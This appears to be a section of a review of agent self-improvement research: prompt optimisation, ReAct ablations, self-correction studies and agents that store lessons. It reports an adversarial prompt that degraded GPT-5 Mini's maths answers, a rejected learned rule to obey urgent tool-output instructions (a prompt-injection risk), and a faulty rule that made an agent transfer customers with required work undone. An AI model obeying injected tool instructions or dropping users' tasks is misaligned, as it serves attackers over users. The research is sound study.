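For HotpotQA, the original instruction for the second search was simply to write a query. GEPA's version is more than a page long. It tells the model to look for what the first search missed, for example by searching for a whole region if the first document covers only one parish.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B to compare GEPA with GRPO on six tasks. GRPO had 24,000 trials per task, each a single scored run of the system.

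| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

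GEPA outscored GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from HotpotQA and HoVer, which both require finding documents. On the other four tasks, GEPA led by less than one point on average, and GRPO won by six points on AIME.

The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer trials compares the 678 trials GEPA took to find its best prompt on IFBench with GRPO's full 24,000. But GEPA's total budget for IFBench was 3,593 trials, about a seventh of GRPO's. That is still a large saving, and GEPA spent most of its trials on validation rather than learning.

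A prompt can also be reused on another model, even one whose weights outsiders can't change directly. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points. People can also read a prompt, though they may not be able to tell what it does. When Agrawal and colleagues set GEPA to search for harmful prompts, it found one that added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with a placeholder instead of a number.

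### What a fair comparison must hold equal

GEPA changes prompts using error messages and explanations, while GRPO changes weights using only a score. GEPA's advantage could therefore come from the richer feedback. A fair comparison would give the same text to a method that changes prompts and one that changes weights, such as GEPA and SDPO. Song and colleagues' comparison with Feedback Descent comes closer because both methods used written critiques, and changing the weights won by a wide margin.

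These results need not conflict. A better prompt can get a model to search for the missing document because the model can already search. It may not help a model that cannot work through a logic puzzle even with good instructions. GRPO outperformed GEPA on AIME, which fits this explanation, but confirming it would require testing both methods on the same range of tasks.

Both methods should also start from the same model, prompt and tools, and get the same help from stronger models. Researchers should put comparable effort into choosing settings for each, because a badly tuned method is easy to beat. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA in 24,000 trials, and a different set-up might have done better. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, but they report a similar result when GRPO could change all the weights.

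Counting trials makes sense when each one involves an expensive tool, but it leaves out computation. Training needs more computation per trial, while a long prompt adds computation to every later use. The count should include trials used for validation, and both methods should run until they stop improving or have used the same amount of resources.

Finally, researchers should score both methods on unseen tasks, with the same number of attempts, and check whether other abilities change. After Qwen3-8B was trained on programming with SDPO, its average score on four unrelated measures fell from 43.5 to 42.4. An operator using a specialised prompt can avoid such side effects by leaving the prompt out of other jobs. Researchers could test the two methods directly by putting Agent-Reflex's recovery rules in one agent's prompt, training another agent on them, and comparing the agents with equal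 resources.

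## Later tests of whether written reasoning and reflection cause the gains

ReAct and Reflexion each add several things at once, so researchers use ablations, which change one part and keep the rest the same, to find out which part raises the score. The written text may help the model reason, or a second attempt may succeed by chance. The worked examples in the prompt may resemble the test task closely enough for the model to copy them. The signal that ends the loop may also reveal information about the correct answer, since a model that learns its answer was wrong can rule that answer out.

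### Changing ReAct's worked examples

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma and two co-authors looked for the cause of ReAct's success in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They changed only the two worked examples in the prompt, varying where the thoughts appeared, what the thoughts contained, and how closely the examples matched the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Instruct played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60. The table gives the percentage of games completed.

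| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts placed at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts with no information about the task | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
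| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The GPT models did better when all the thoughts came before the first action, so their gains did not come from alternating thought and action. Empty thoughts made little difference to the two GPT-3.5 models and raised GPT-4's score, but they cut Claude 3 Opus's score by almost half.

Every model nearly always failed when both examples came from another type of task, even though the tasks share most of their actions. Heating an object, for instance, involves picking it up and putting it in the microwave. Yet GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate at placing objects fell from 18% to zero when the examples showed heating instead of placing.

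Verma and colleagues conclude that similarity between the examples and the task, rather than reasoning, explains ReAct's performance. The collapse in the last row is strong evidence that these models depended on examples similar to the task. The evidence that reasoning does not contribute is weaker, because a prompt with all its thoughts at the start still contains reasoning, and the result for Claude 3 Opus suggests that the content of the thoughts can matter. Two examples of the wrong task may also have misled the models about what to do.

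### Models that reason without worked examples

None of the four models had the training that lets current agents reason without worked examples, so the objection about similarity doesn't apply to those agents in the same form. Whether they do better with written reasoning than without it depends on the task.

*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) compared ReAct with and without thoughts. On tasks that required planning and keeping track of progress, ordinary models did much worse without thoughts, while reasoning models mostly performed about as well. On simpler tasks, both kinds of model did better without thoughts. *ReflAct* (2025) found that ReAct beat an agent without thoughts across three text environments, including ALFWorld.

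Results for tool use are mixed. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, most models improved when they switched to thinking mode, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one task, the agent had to find where a clash took place. It found the answer without thinking mode by trying the two countries named in the question one after the other, but failed with thinking mode because it tried to infer other locations. *ToolSearcher* (2026) found no overall benefit from thinking mode when three general-purpose models chose among many tools. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) found no consistent benefit from making customer-service agents write a thought before every step.

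### Self-correction with and without the answer key

The main criticism of reflection came from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop once they matched. In the other, the model had to judge its answers without that check. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and the same 100 HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

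| Model | Condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | First answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | With answer key | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Without key, two rounds | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | First answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4 | With answer key | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 | Without key, two rounds | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The key prevents correct answers from being revised and rules out options already found wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that guessed at random among the remaining options would fix a quarter of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on the first retry and a third of the rest on the second. Each retry would add 6.05 points, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 achieved by reviewing its answers.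 The key alone could therefore account for most of that gain.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. Its changes made correct answers wrong more often than they made wrong answers correct. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised either model's score above that of its first answers.

Asking a model to review its answer may itself suggest that the answer is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on answers they had just given. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy about three times as much as "Are you absolutely certain about that?", although neither contained any evidence about the answer.

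### Extra attempts and fuller instructions

As in the tests of code repair, a fair comparison gives each method the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues did this for self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent answers, and multi-agent debate, a method related to reflection in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer per problem scored 76.7%. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. Debate therefore improved on a single answer, but by less than voting did.

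*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) made the equivalent comparison for self-correction. Five models either revised their first answer or answered the question afresh, and the researchers repeated each condition ten times. On a four-option mathematics test and a test of reasoning about time, eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. In the other two, both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revision lowered the score from 82.9% to 80.9% in mathematics and raised it from 53.0% to 54.8% on the time questions. Revision made all five models less accurate at guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review. Part of that loss came from a prompt that invited the models to disagree, and a more neutral prompt reduced it.

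Newer models did not reverse the pattern. On the mathematics test, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% after revision, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. Non-expert human crowdworkers in the same experiment improved from 83% to 88%.

Some apparent gains from self-correction come from an unclear first prompt. One of the Self-Refine tasks required a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly say that the model had to include all of them. The feedback step pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues ran this task with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% without self-correction and fell to 75.1% with it.

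### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't notice the error or because it can't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one solution, the model left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting four words alphabetically. Such errors are obvious to people, and the annotators almost always agreed on where they were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions.

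The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the faulty step. It replaced that step with a different one and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. The correction rate was therefore at least roughly twice as high with the location, though most wrong answers stayed wrong.

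Rewriting steps also made as many as 11% of the right answers wrong, so the benefit of rewriting depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on one task, tracking objects as people swap them, correction would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. In their simulations of less reliable error finders, the finder had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time on most tasks before correction did more good than harm. GPT-4's overall accuracy at finding errors was lower than that.

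Telling a model where its mistake is helps more than telling it only whether its answer is right. Tao and colleagues told their five models only whether each answer was right or wrong. On a four-option question, a model that discards the rejected answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, but GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17%, because they often repeated the rejected answer. The feedback still raised every model's overall score, largely because the models kept at least 97% of their correct answers.

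Even without feedback on whether an answer was correct, however, the five models revised wrong answers in mathematics between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. They could partly detect their mistakes, but they often replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Tests, checkable answers and training

The answer-key criticism applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA results but not to its strongest ones, which relied on feedback from the game or from running tests. An agent in real use could have similar feedback. Huang and colleagues' claim is about reasoning with no outside feedback, and they recommend using unit tests, search engines and calculators where they are available.

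Rereading its own text can still help a model solve a mathematics problem. Tao and colleagues argue that rereading can't reduce a model's uncertainty about an answer, because the text contains no new information. But the wording of a mathematics problem already determines the answer. The model needs more computation to find it, and a second pass supplies some. This should help most when checking an answer is easier than finding one.

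Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* In one of their tasks, the model has to assign true or false to a set of variables so that a logical formula holds. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check by substituting the values. After a single review without outside feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not change any correct answers to wrong ones.

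The researchers did not test whether using the same computation differently, such as for longer reasoning before the first answer, would have helped as much. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because replacing each answer with a fresh attempt would leave the average score unchanged and lose some correct answers. Gains were smaller and less consistent on tasks where answers are harder to check. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

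Developers can also train models to correct themselves. *AhaPro* (2026) cites SCoRe, a method by Kumar and colleagues that does this with reinforcement learning over several turns. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection and tries again, and training rewards the reflection if the second attempt succeeds. Such training is a fair reply to the "cannot" in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, but it still requires a verifier to judge the attempts.

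### Reflection in reasoning models and newer agents

Models that reason at length often reach an answer and then continue to check it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight such models, counting everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections only confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These results don't measure how much the written reasoning before the first answer helped.

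Reflective text was more useful as training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on solutions cut off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens equal across versions. Models trained on the longest versions scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the improvement, and corrections for only 0.3.

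Simply instructing an agent to reflect has achieved little in recent tests. In a pilot experiment in *ReFlect* (2026), the prompt required a structured self-check during the task. With a Qwen model, the check changed the course of one of 60 runs, replacing one wrong answer with another. With Llama-3.3-70B, it changed none of the 60 runs. On two of the six task types, all of Qwen's checks were boilerplate, such as a statement that there were no contradictions.

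*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested a much stronger agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the Claude Code scaffold. The agent had to turn a short description into a working fluid simulation, and a task counted as solved only if the computed velocities and pressures were close enough to a reference solution. The agent solved 106 of 110 tasks, and it solved the same number when instructed to reflect on its files before running the simulation.

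The matching scores are weaker evidence against reflection than they appear. With only four failures left, even a useful instruction could not have improved the score much, and Shi and Zhang ran each version only once. The ordinary prompt already told the agent to compare its plan with a tutorial point by point and state every deviation before writing a file, so the experiment shows that a second instruction to check added nothing to the first.

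Other changes had large effects on the same benchmark. Without access to tutorials, the agent solved 89 tasks instead of 106. It also solved fewer tasks when it was allowed fewer simulation commands: 79 with at most two, 85 with three, 99 with five and 106 with ten. Most tasks need at least two commands, one to build the grid and one to run the simulation, so the gains beyond two commands came largely from reading errors and trying again. Some complex tasks needed more than two commands even without errors, so these figures somewhat overstate the value of repair.

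### The separate value of a verifier, a diagnosis and a retry

Replacing an answer with an independent second attempt does not make it more likely to be correct. If a perfect verifier chose between the two, a model that is right 60% of the time would end with a correct answer 84% of the time, by the pass@k formula. Voting is less reliable than a perfect verifier, but it still beat debate in Huang and colleagues' comparison without needing a verifier.

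The verifier has the best-supported effect of the three. It stops the model from changing correct answers, and even models that were poor at repairing wrong answers benefited from this. The verifier does not have to be a separate system if the model can check its own answer reliably, as in the logic puzzles.

The value of a diagnosis is harder to establish and seems to depend on whether it changes what the model does next. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) split reflection into parts for a forecasting task. Llama-3.3-70B predicted whether deaths in an armed conflict would rise sharply over the next two weeks, in 310 cases from five countries. In the full system, the model chose a label for its uncertainty, and each label led to a different action. For example, if the sources conflicted, the model compared them one by one. The table gives the F1 score, which runs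 from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed escalations and false alarms.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Forecast without reflection | 0.278 |
| Free reflection | 0.297 |
| Reflection with five diagnostic questions | 0.296 |
| Labels for uncertainty, same action for all | 0.304 |
| Different actions, chosen at random | 0.338 |
| Different actions, matched to the label | 0.379 |

The diagnostic questions and the labels added almost nothing until they led to different actions. Even actions chosen at random appeared to help, so part of the gain may come from trying something different rather than from an accurate diagnosis. The differences between neighbouring rows are small and could be due to chance, although matching actions to labels also helped in a partial replication with GPT-4o.

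Tyen and colleagues' experiment fits the same explanation, because a model given the location of an error can restart from there. A Reflexion lesson that the lamp is on desk 1 is useful in the same way, whereas a general resolution to be more careful doesn't give the model anything new to do.

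## Experiments on agents that keep lessons from one task to the next

In Reflexion, the lessons an agent drew from a task helped it retry that task. Agents in regular use seldom get exactly the same task twice, so researchers have built agents that apply lessons to different tasks, still without changing the model's weights.

### What the agent stores

The simplest option is to store the raw trajectory, which the scaffold retrieves when a similar task comes up. A written rule, such as a note to add baggage fees before comparing fares, is shorter. A skill is a reusable procedure in words or code, such as a routine that searches for flights and sorts them by total price. An agent can also change its own scaffold, for example by adding a price check before every booking call. Rules, skills and scaffold changes take up less context than trajectories, but a model has to identify which details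 of an attempt mattered, and it can get them wrong.

In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) stored both trajectories and rules. Their agent first practised on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it failed. GPT-4 then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task and looked for patterns among successes on different tasks. It could add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down, and the scaffold deleted any rule whose vote count fell to zero. On a new task, the agent read all the rules and the most similar successful trajectories, and had one attempt.

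One of ExpeL's rules told the agent to consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it, so the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners first, while a ReAct agent searched elsewhere and ran out of time. The rule applies in any kitchen, unlike Reflexion's lesson that the lamp was on desk 1. ExpeL raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld, whereas Reflexion needed three rounds of retries to reach 40% and 54%. When GPT-4 also read Reflexion's reflections while writing the rules, the success rate on HotpotQA was only 29%, possibly because some reflections were false.

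In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns as it works through a stream of tasks, without a separate practice phase. A language model judges each attempt without an answer key, then writes lessons from both successes and failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.8% of tasks with these lessons, 42.1% with raw trajectories and 40.5% with no memory. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so some lessons may have come from tasks nearly identical to the ones they later helped with.

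### Learning from failures alone

ExpeL and ReasoningBank both had successes to learn from, but an agent facing unfamiliar work may have none. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested what agents learn when only their failures count. If S_t is what the agent has stored after task t, and S_0 is empty, then

S_t = S_(t−1) if attempt t succeeded

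S_t = U(S_(t−1), τ_t) if attempt t failed

where τ_t is the trajectory and U is the model that updates the memory. The experimenters used a verifier to decide which case applied. They did not tell the agent or U the outcome, or that only failures led to updates.

The researchers ran this design with three methods. ReasoningBank stores lessons, SkillOpt edits a single skill document, and Evo-Harness rewrites guidance that the scaffold adds to the context. They used ten models, from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not every model with every method. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, and corrected versions of WebArena and the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. For each model, the researchers chose tasks that it had failed in all three attempts.

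They then measured repair and generalisation separately. To measure repair, they had the agent retry the failed tasks that led to each update, once per task. To measure generalisation, they froze the memory at intervals and tested the agent on a fixed set of tasks it had never seen. The table shows some of the results on unseen tasks, as percentages of tasks completed for WebArena and average scores out of 100 for WebShop.

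| Environment | Model | Method | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Reddit | Qwen3.5-4B | ReasoningBank | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| WebArena, Reddit | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| WebArena, shop administration | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ReasoningBank | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol | Evo-Harness | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| WebShop | GLM-5.1 | SkillOpt | 27.4 | 27.7 |
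| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B | SkillOpt | 21.6 | 32.2 |

Most agents ended near or below their starting score. Some of the declines amount to only a few tasks. On the Reddit set, which has 27 tasks, a fall from 55.6% to 48.1% is a difference of two. But the pattern held across methods and environments, and in a longer run of 800 ALFWorld tasks. SkillOpt's scores fluctuated less, perhaps because it keeps only edits that raise the score on a separate validation set.

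The same agents did repair some of their old failures, succeeding on between 3.5% and 15.4% of retries on the four WebArena sites. Some of these successes may be luck. An agent that completes a task one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, three times in the screening and once in the experiment, and would still succeed on one retry in ten without any lesson.

### Faulty lessons

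Three annotators traced stored lessons back to the failed attempts that produced them. They found four kinds of fault, and one update could have several. The table gives the share of updates with each fault, as a range across environments and, for Qwen3.5-27B, across methods.

| Fault | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits an action that contributed to the failure | Recommends an exhaustive search that used up the agent's steps | 28–44% | 20–32% |
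| Misidentifies the cause | Treats the filters on a wrong category page as proof that it is the right page | 31–53% | 25–39% |
| Drops a condition or overstates certainty | Turns "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page" | 24–35% | 20–26% |
| Gives a harmful instruction | Transfers a customer after three failed explanations, even if repairs remain | 33–43% | 23–27% |

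In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It checked all ten drawers and then found the statue on the first shelf, but left it there and ran out of steps looking for the lamp. In the lesson it stored, the agent praised this "systematic" search and recommended finishing one type of container before starting another. The experiment is partly responsible for such misplaced credit, because a model that doesn't know an attempt failed may describe it as a success.

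The rule about transferring customers affected later tasks. In one, a customer asked for step-by-step help with data roaming. The agent planned to give it, but then cited the rule and transferred the customer, leaving six required actions undone. In another, the agent itself confused the customer by asking them to find menu items that were really the names of diagnostic commands, and then cited the rule again. The researchers did not rerun these conversations without the rule, so they can't say whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

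Removing faulty lessons was not enough to make the rest useful on new tasks. In five set-ups, the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand. The agents fixed slightly more of their earlier failures in all five, but in four the final score on unseen tasks was no higher than with no lessons. The remaining lessons were correct but tied to the specific steps and conditions of the task they came from.

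### Why successful examples helped more than feedback

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues then relaxed the design for Qwen3.5-27B. Learning only from successes produced larger gains on unseen tasks than learning only from failures, and the highest final scores on all four WebArena sites. Learning from both also helped, but generally less. Showing the model the verifier's feedback on its failures gave smaller gains, even though this feedback sometimes included the expected tool call with its arguments. Letting the agent return to the environment to investigate a failure also gave modest gains, and allowing 20 extra turns instead of ten added little.

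A plausible reason for the difference is that a successful trajectory contains a whole sequence of actions that works, while an explanation of a failure may correct one step and leave the rest unknown. ExpeL's use of successful attempts fits this explanation. But the successes and failures also came from different tasks. The model had completed the first group three times out of three and failed the second every time. Easier tasks may produce more widely useful lessons whether or not the attempt succeeds.

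### How a wrong rule can return after deletion

A faulty rule can also affect what the agent learns later. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction:

stored rule → trajectory → retrieved records → new rule

Suppose an agent has stored the rule "search every drawer first". It follows the rule on its next task, eventually finds the object and succeeds. The record of that task shows a search of the drawers followed by success, so a model that summarises the record may infer the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the record is still in memory.

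Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and outcomes but discards rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and either reads them directly or has the model turn them into temporary guidance. The guidance can describe action patterns that worked, an overall strategy, or mistakes to avoid. To choose among these four modes, the scaffold usually looks up the outcomes of up to ten similar tasks and scores each mode m:

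score(m) = r_m + 0.5 × √(log N / n_m)

Here r_m is the mode's average reward on those tasks, with more weight on closer and more recent ones. N is the number of tasks looked up, and n_m is how many of them used mode m. A success earns 1, minus 0.05 if the mode needed an extra call to the model. The second term encourages the agent to try less-used modes. With ten tasks, it adds 0.54 to a mode used twice and 0.38 to a mode used four times.

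Wang and colleagues compared this design with agents that stored trajectories, rules or both, and with four existing methods. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, followed by tests on unseen tasks with its memory frozen. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of elementary science tasks. AutoRefine stores skills but regularly deletes those with the worst record. The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks completed after the last round, averaged over three runs.

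| Model and benchmark | ReAct | Reflexion | ExpeL | AutoRefine | Trajectories | Rules | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 15.3 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
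| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
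| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 52.9 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine pairs. Stored rules did worse than stored trajectories in seven, but they beat ReAct, which has no memory across tasks, in all nine. The paper's title overstates the result, since most of these agents did better with memory than without it. The exceptions were mainly with Llama-4-Scout, which completed 7.2% of ALFWorld games with ExpeL and 29.3% with plain ReAct.

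The most direct test of the remedy compared agents that stored freshly written guidance after using it with agents that discarded it. Discarding it gave better results in all four cases tested. It raised Llama-4-Scout's score on ALFWorld from 26.7% to 54.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 92.7% to 96.0%.

The evidence for the loop itself is weaker. The researchers flagged a rule as bad if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from trajectories that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too. But the agent may retrieve some rules more often on harder tasks, which would produce the same correlation. Anti-Persistence doesn't rule out the loop, because bad guidance can still shape the trajectories it keeps.

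### ReAct and Reflexion on unseen tasks

The experiment also reran two of the original methods on models from 2025 and 2026. Reflexion scored higher than ReAct in all nine pairs, by 12 points on average. The smallest gap was 0.3 points, for Gemma-4-31B on ScienceWorld, which is well within the variation between runs.

These scores come from a different test than Shinn and colleagues' experiment, in which the agent retried each failed task and a success on any attempt counted. Wang and colleagues state that all memory came from training tasks and stayed frozen during the tests, and they describe no separate procedure for Reflexion. Under that rule, the agent had one attempt at each unseen task and could use only reflections written about other tasks. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar version of Reflexion of their own, which writes reflections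 after poor attempts and retrieves them in future tasks. If the agent could in fact retry the test tasks, some of the 12 points would come from the extra attempts.

If the general rule did apply, reflections on failures carried over to new tasks far better than the lessons in the failure-only study. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues drew their training tasks at random, so the agents could complete many of them and may have failed others because of a single mistake. A lesson about one mistake is easier to write than a lesson from a task the model has never come close to completing.

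### Testing a lesson before storing it

Discarding every rule also discards the good ones, so Wang and colleagues tried keeping only the skills that GPT-5.5 approved. This raised the WebShop score of an agent with stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the approved skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. A model's approval therefore does not reliably predict whether a lesson will help.

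Tang and colleagues propose testing each lesson before storing it. The model first has to write the lesson in a fixed form: the condition under which it applies, the change in behaviour, the expected effect, and the verifier that can check the result. The scaffold then applies the lesson temporarily and measures its effect on each test task x:

Δ(x) = J(x, with the lesson) − J(x, without it)

where J is the verifier's score from 0 to 1. The agent stores the lesson only if it passes three tests:

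- On eight tasks where the lesson should help, the average of Δ is at least 0.03.
- On 16 tasks chosen to expose over-generalisation, the lesson lowers the score or misses its expected effect in at most 5% of cases. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a single failure blocks the lesson.
- On 16 tasks the agent already solves, the average loss is at most 0.01.

If a lesson improves performance on the target tasks but causes failures elsewhere, the scaffold may narrow the lesson's condition once and test it again. One such lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. It improved performance on the target tasks by 10.4 points, but the agent failed three of the 16 difficult cases because it also applied the lesson to requests to cancel an event or create a second one. The narrower version applied only when exactly one event matched and the user explicitly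 asked to change its time. With this version, the agent failed none of the 16 cases and still improved by 7.6 points on the target tasks.

Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It improved results on several target tasks but failed five of the 16 difficult cases, so the scaffold rejected it. Storing it would have made the agent easy to attack through prompt injection, which is one way accumulated memory can make an agent less safe.

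The paper's main comparison includes methods that run on different models, so the ablation is more informative. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on WebArena and on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, and the share of stored lessons that were harmful on other tasks.

| Version | WebArena | AppWorld | Harmful lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.8 | 78.8 | 3.6 |
| Without the over-generalisation tests | 37.4 | 75.8 | 10.6 |
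| Without the already-solved tasks | 38.2 | 76.9 | 8.1 |
| A model's judgement in place of the verifier | 36.7 | 74.1 | 9.4 |
| Lessons in free text | 35.6 | 72.9 | 11.3 |

The tests reduced harmful lessons more than they raised success. Writing the lesson in a fixed form mattered at least as much as any single test, probably because it forces the model to state when the lesson applies. The method takes a lot of computation, since running 40 test tasks with and without a lesson requires 80 runs, and the agent may propose up to three lessons per task. It also needs a verifier and an environment that can be reset, so an airline could test a rebooking lesson in a simulator but not on its customers' tickets.

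### What success on a repeated task can hide

These studies propose different remedies, but all conclude that success on the original task is a poor reason to keep a lesson. A lesson may leave out a condition it depends on, and that condition still holds when the agent repeats the task. The lamp is still on desk 1, and "always go back" still works if the agent's next step is a new search. Only a different task can reveal the missing condition. In a preliminary experiment, Tang and colleagues found that errors accumulated when an agent stored lessons only because they had improved performance on the task they came from.

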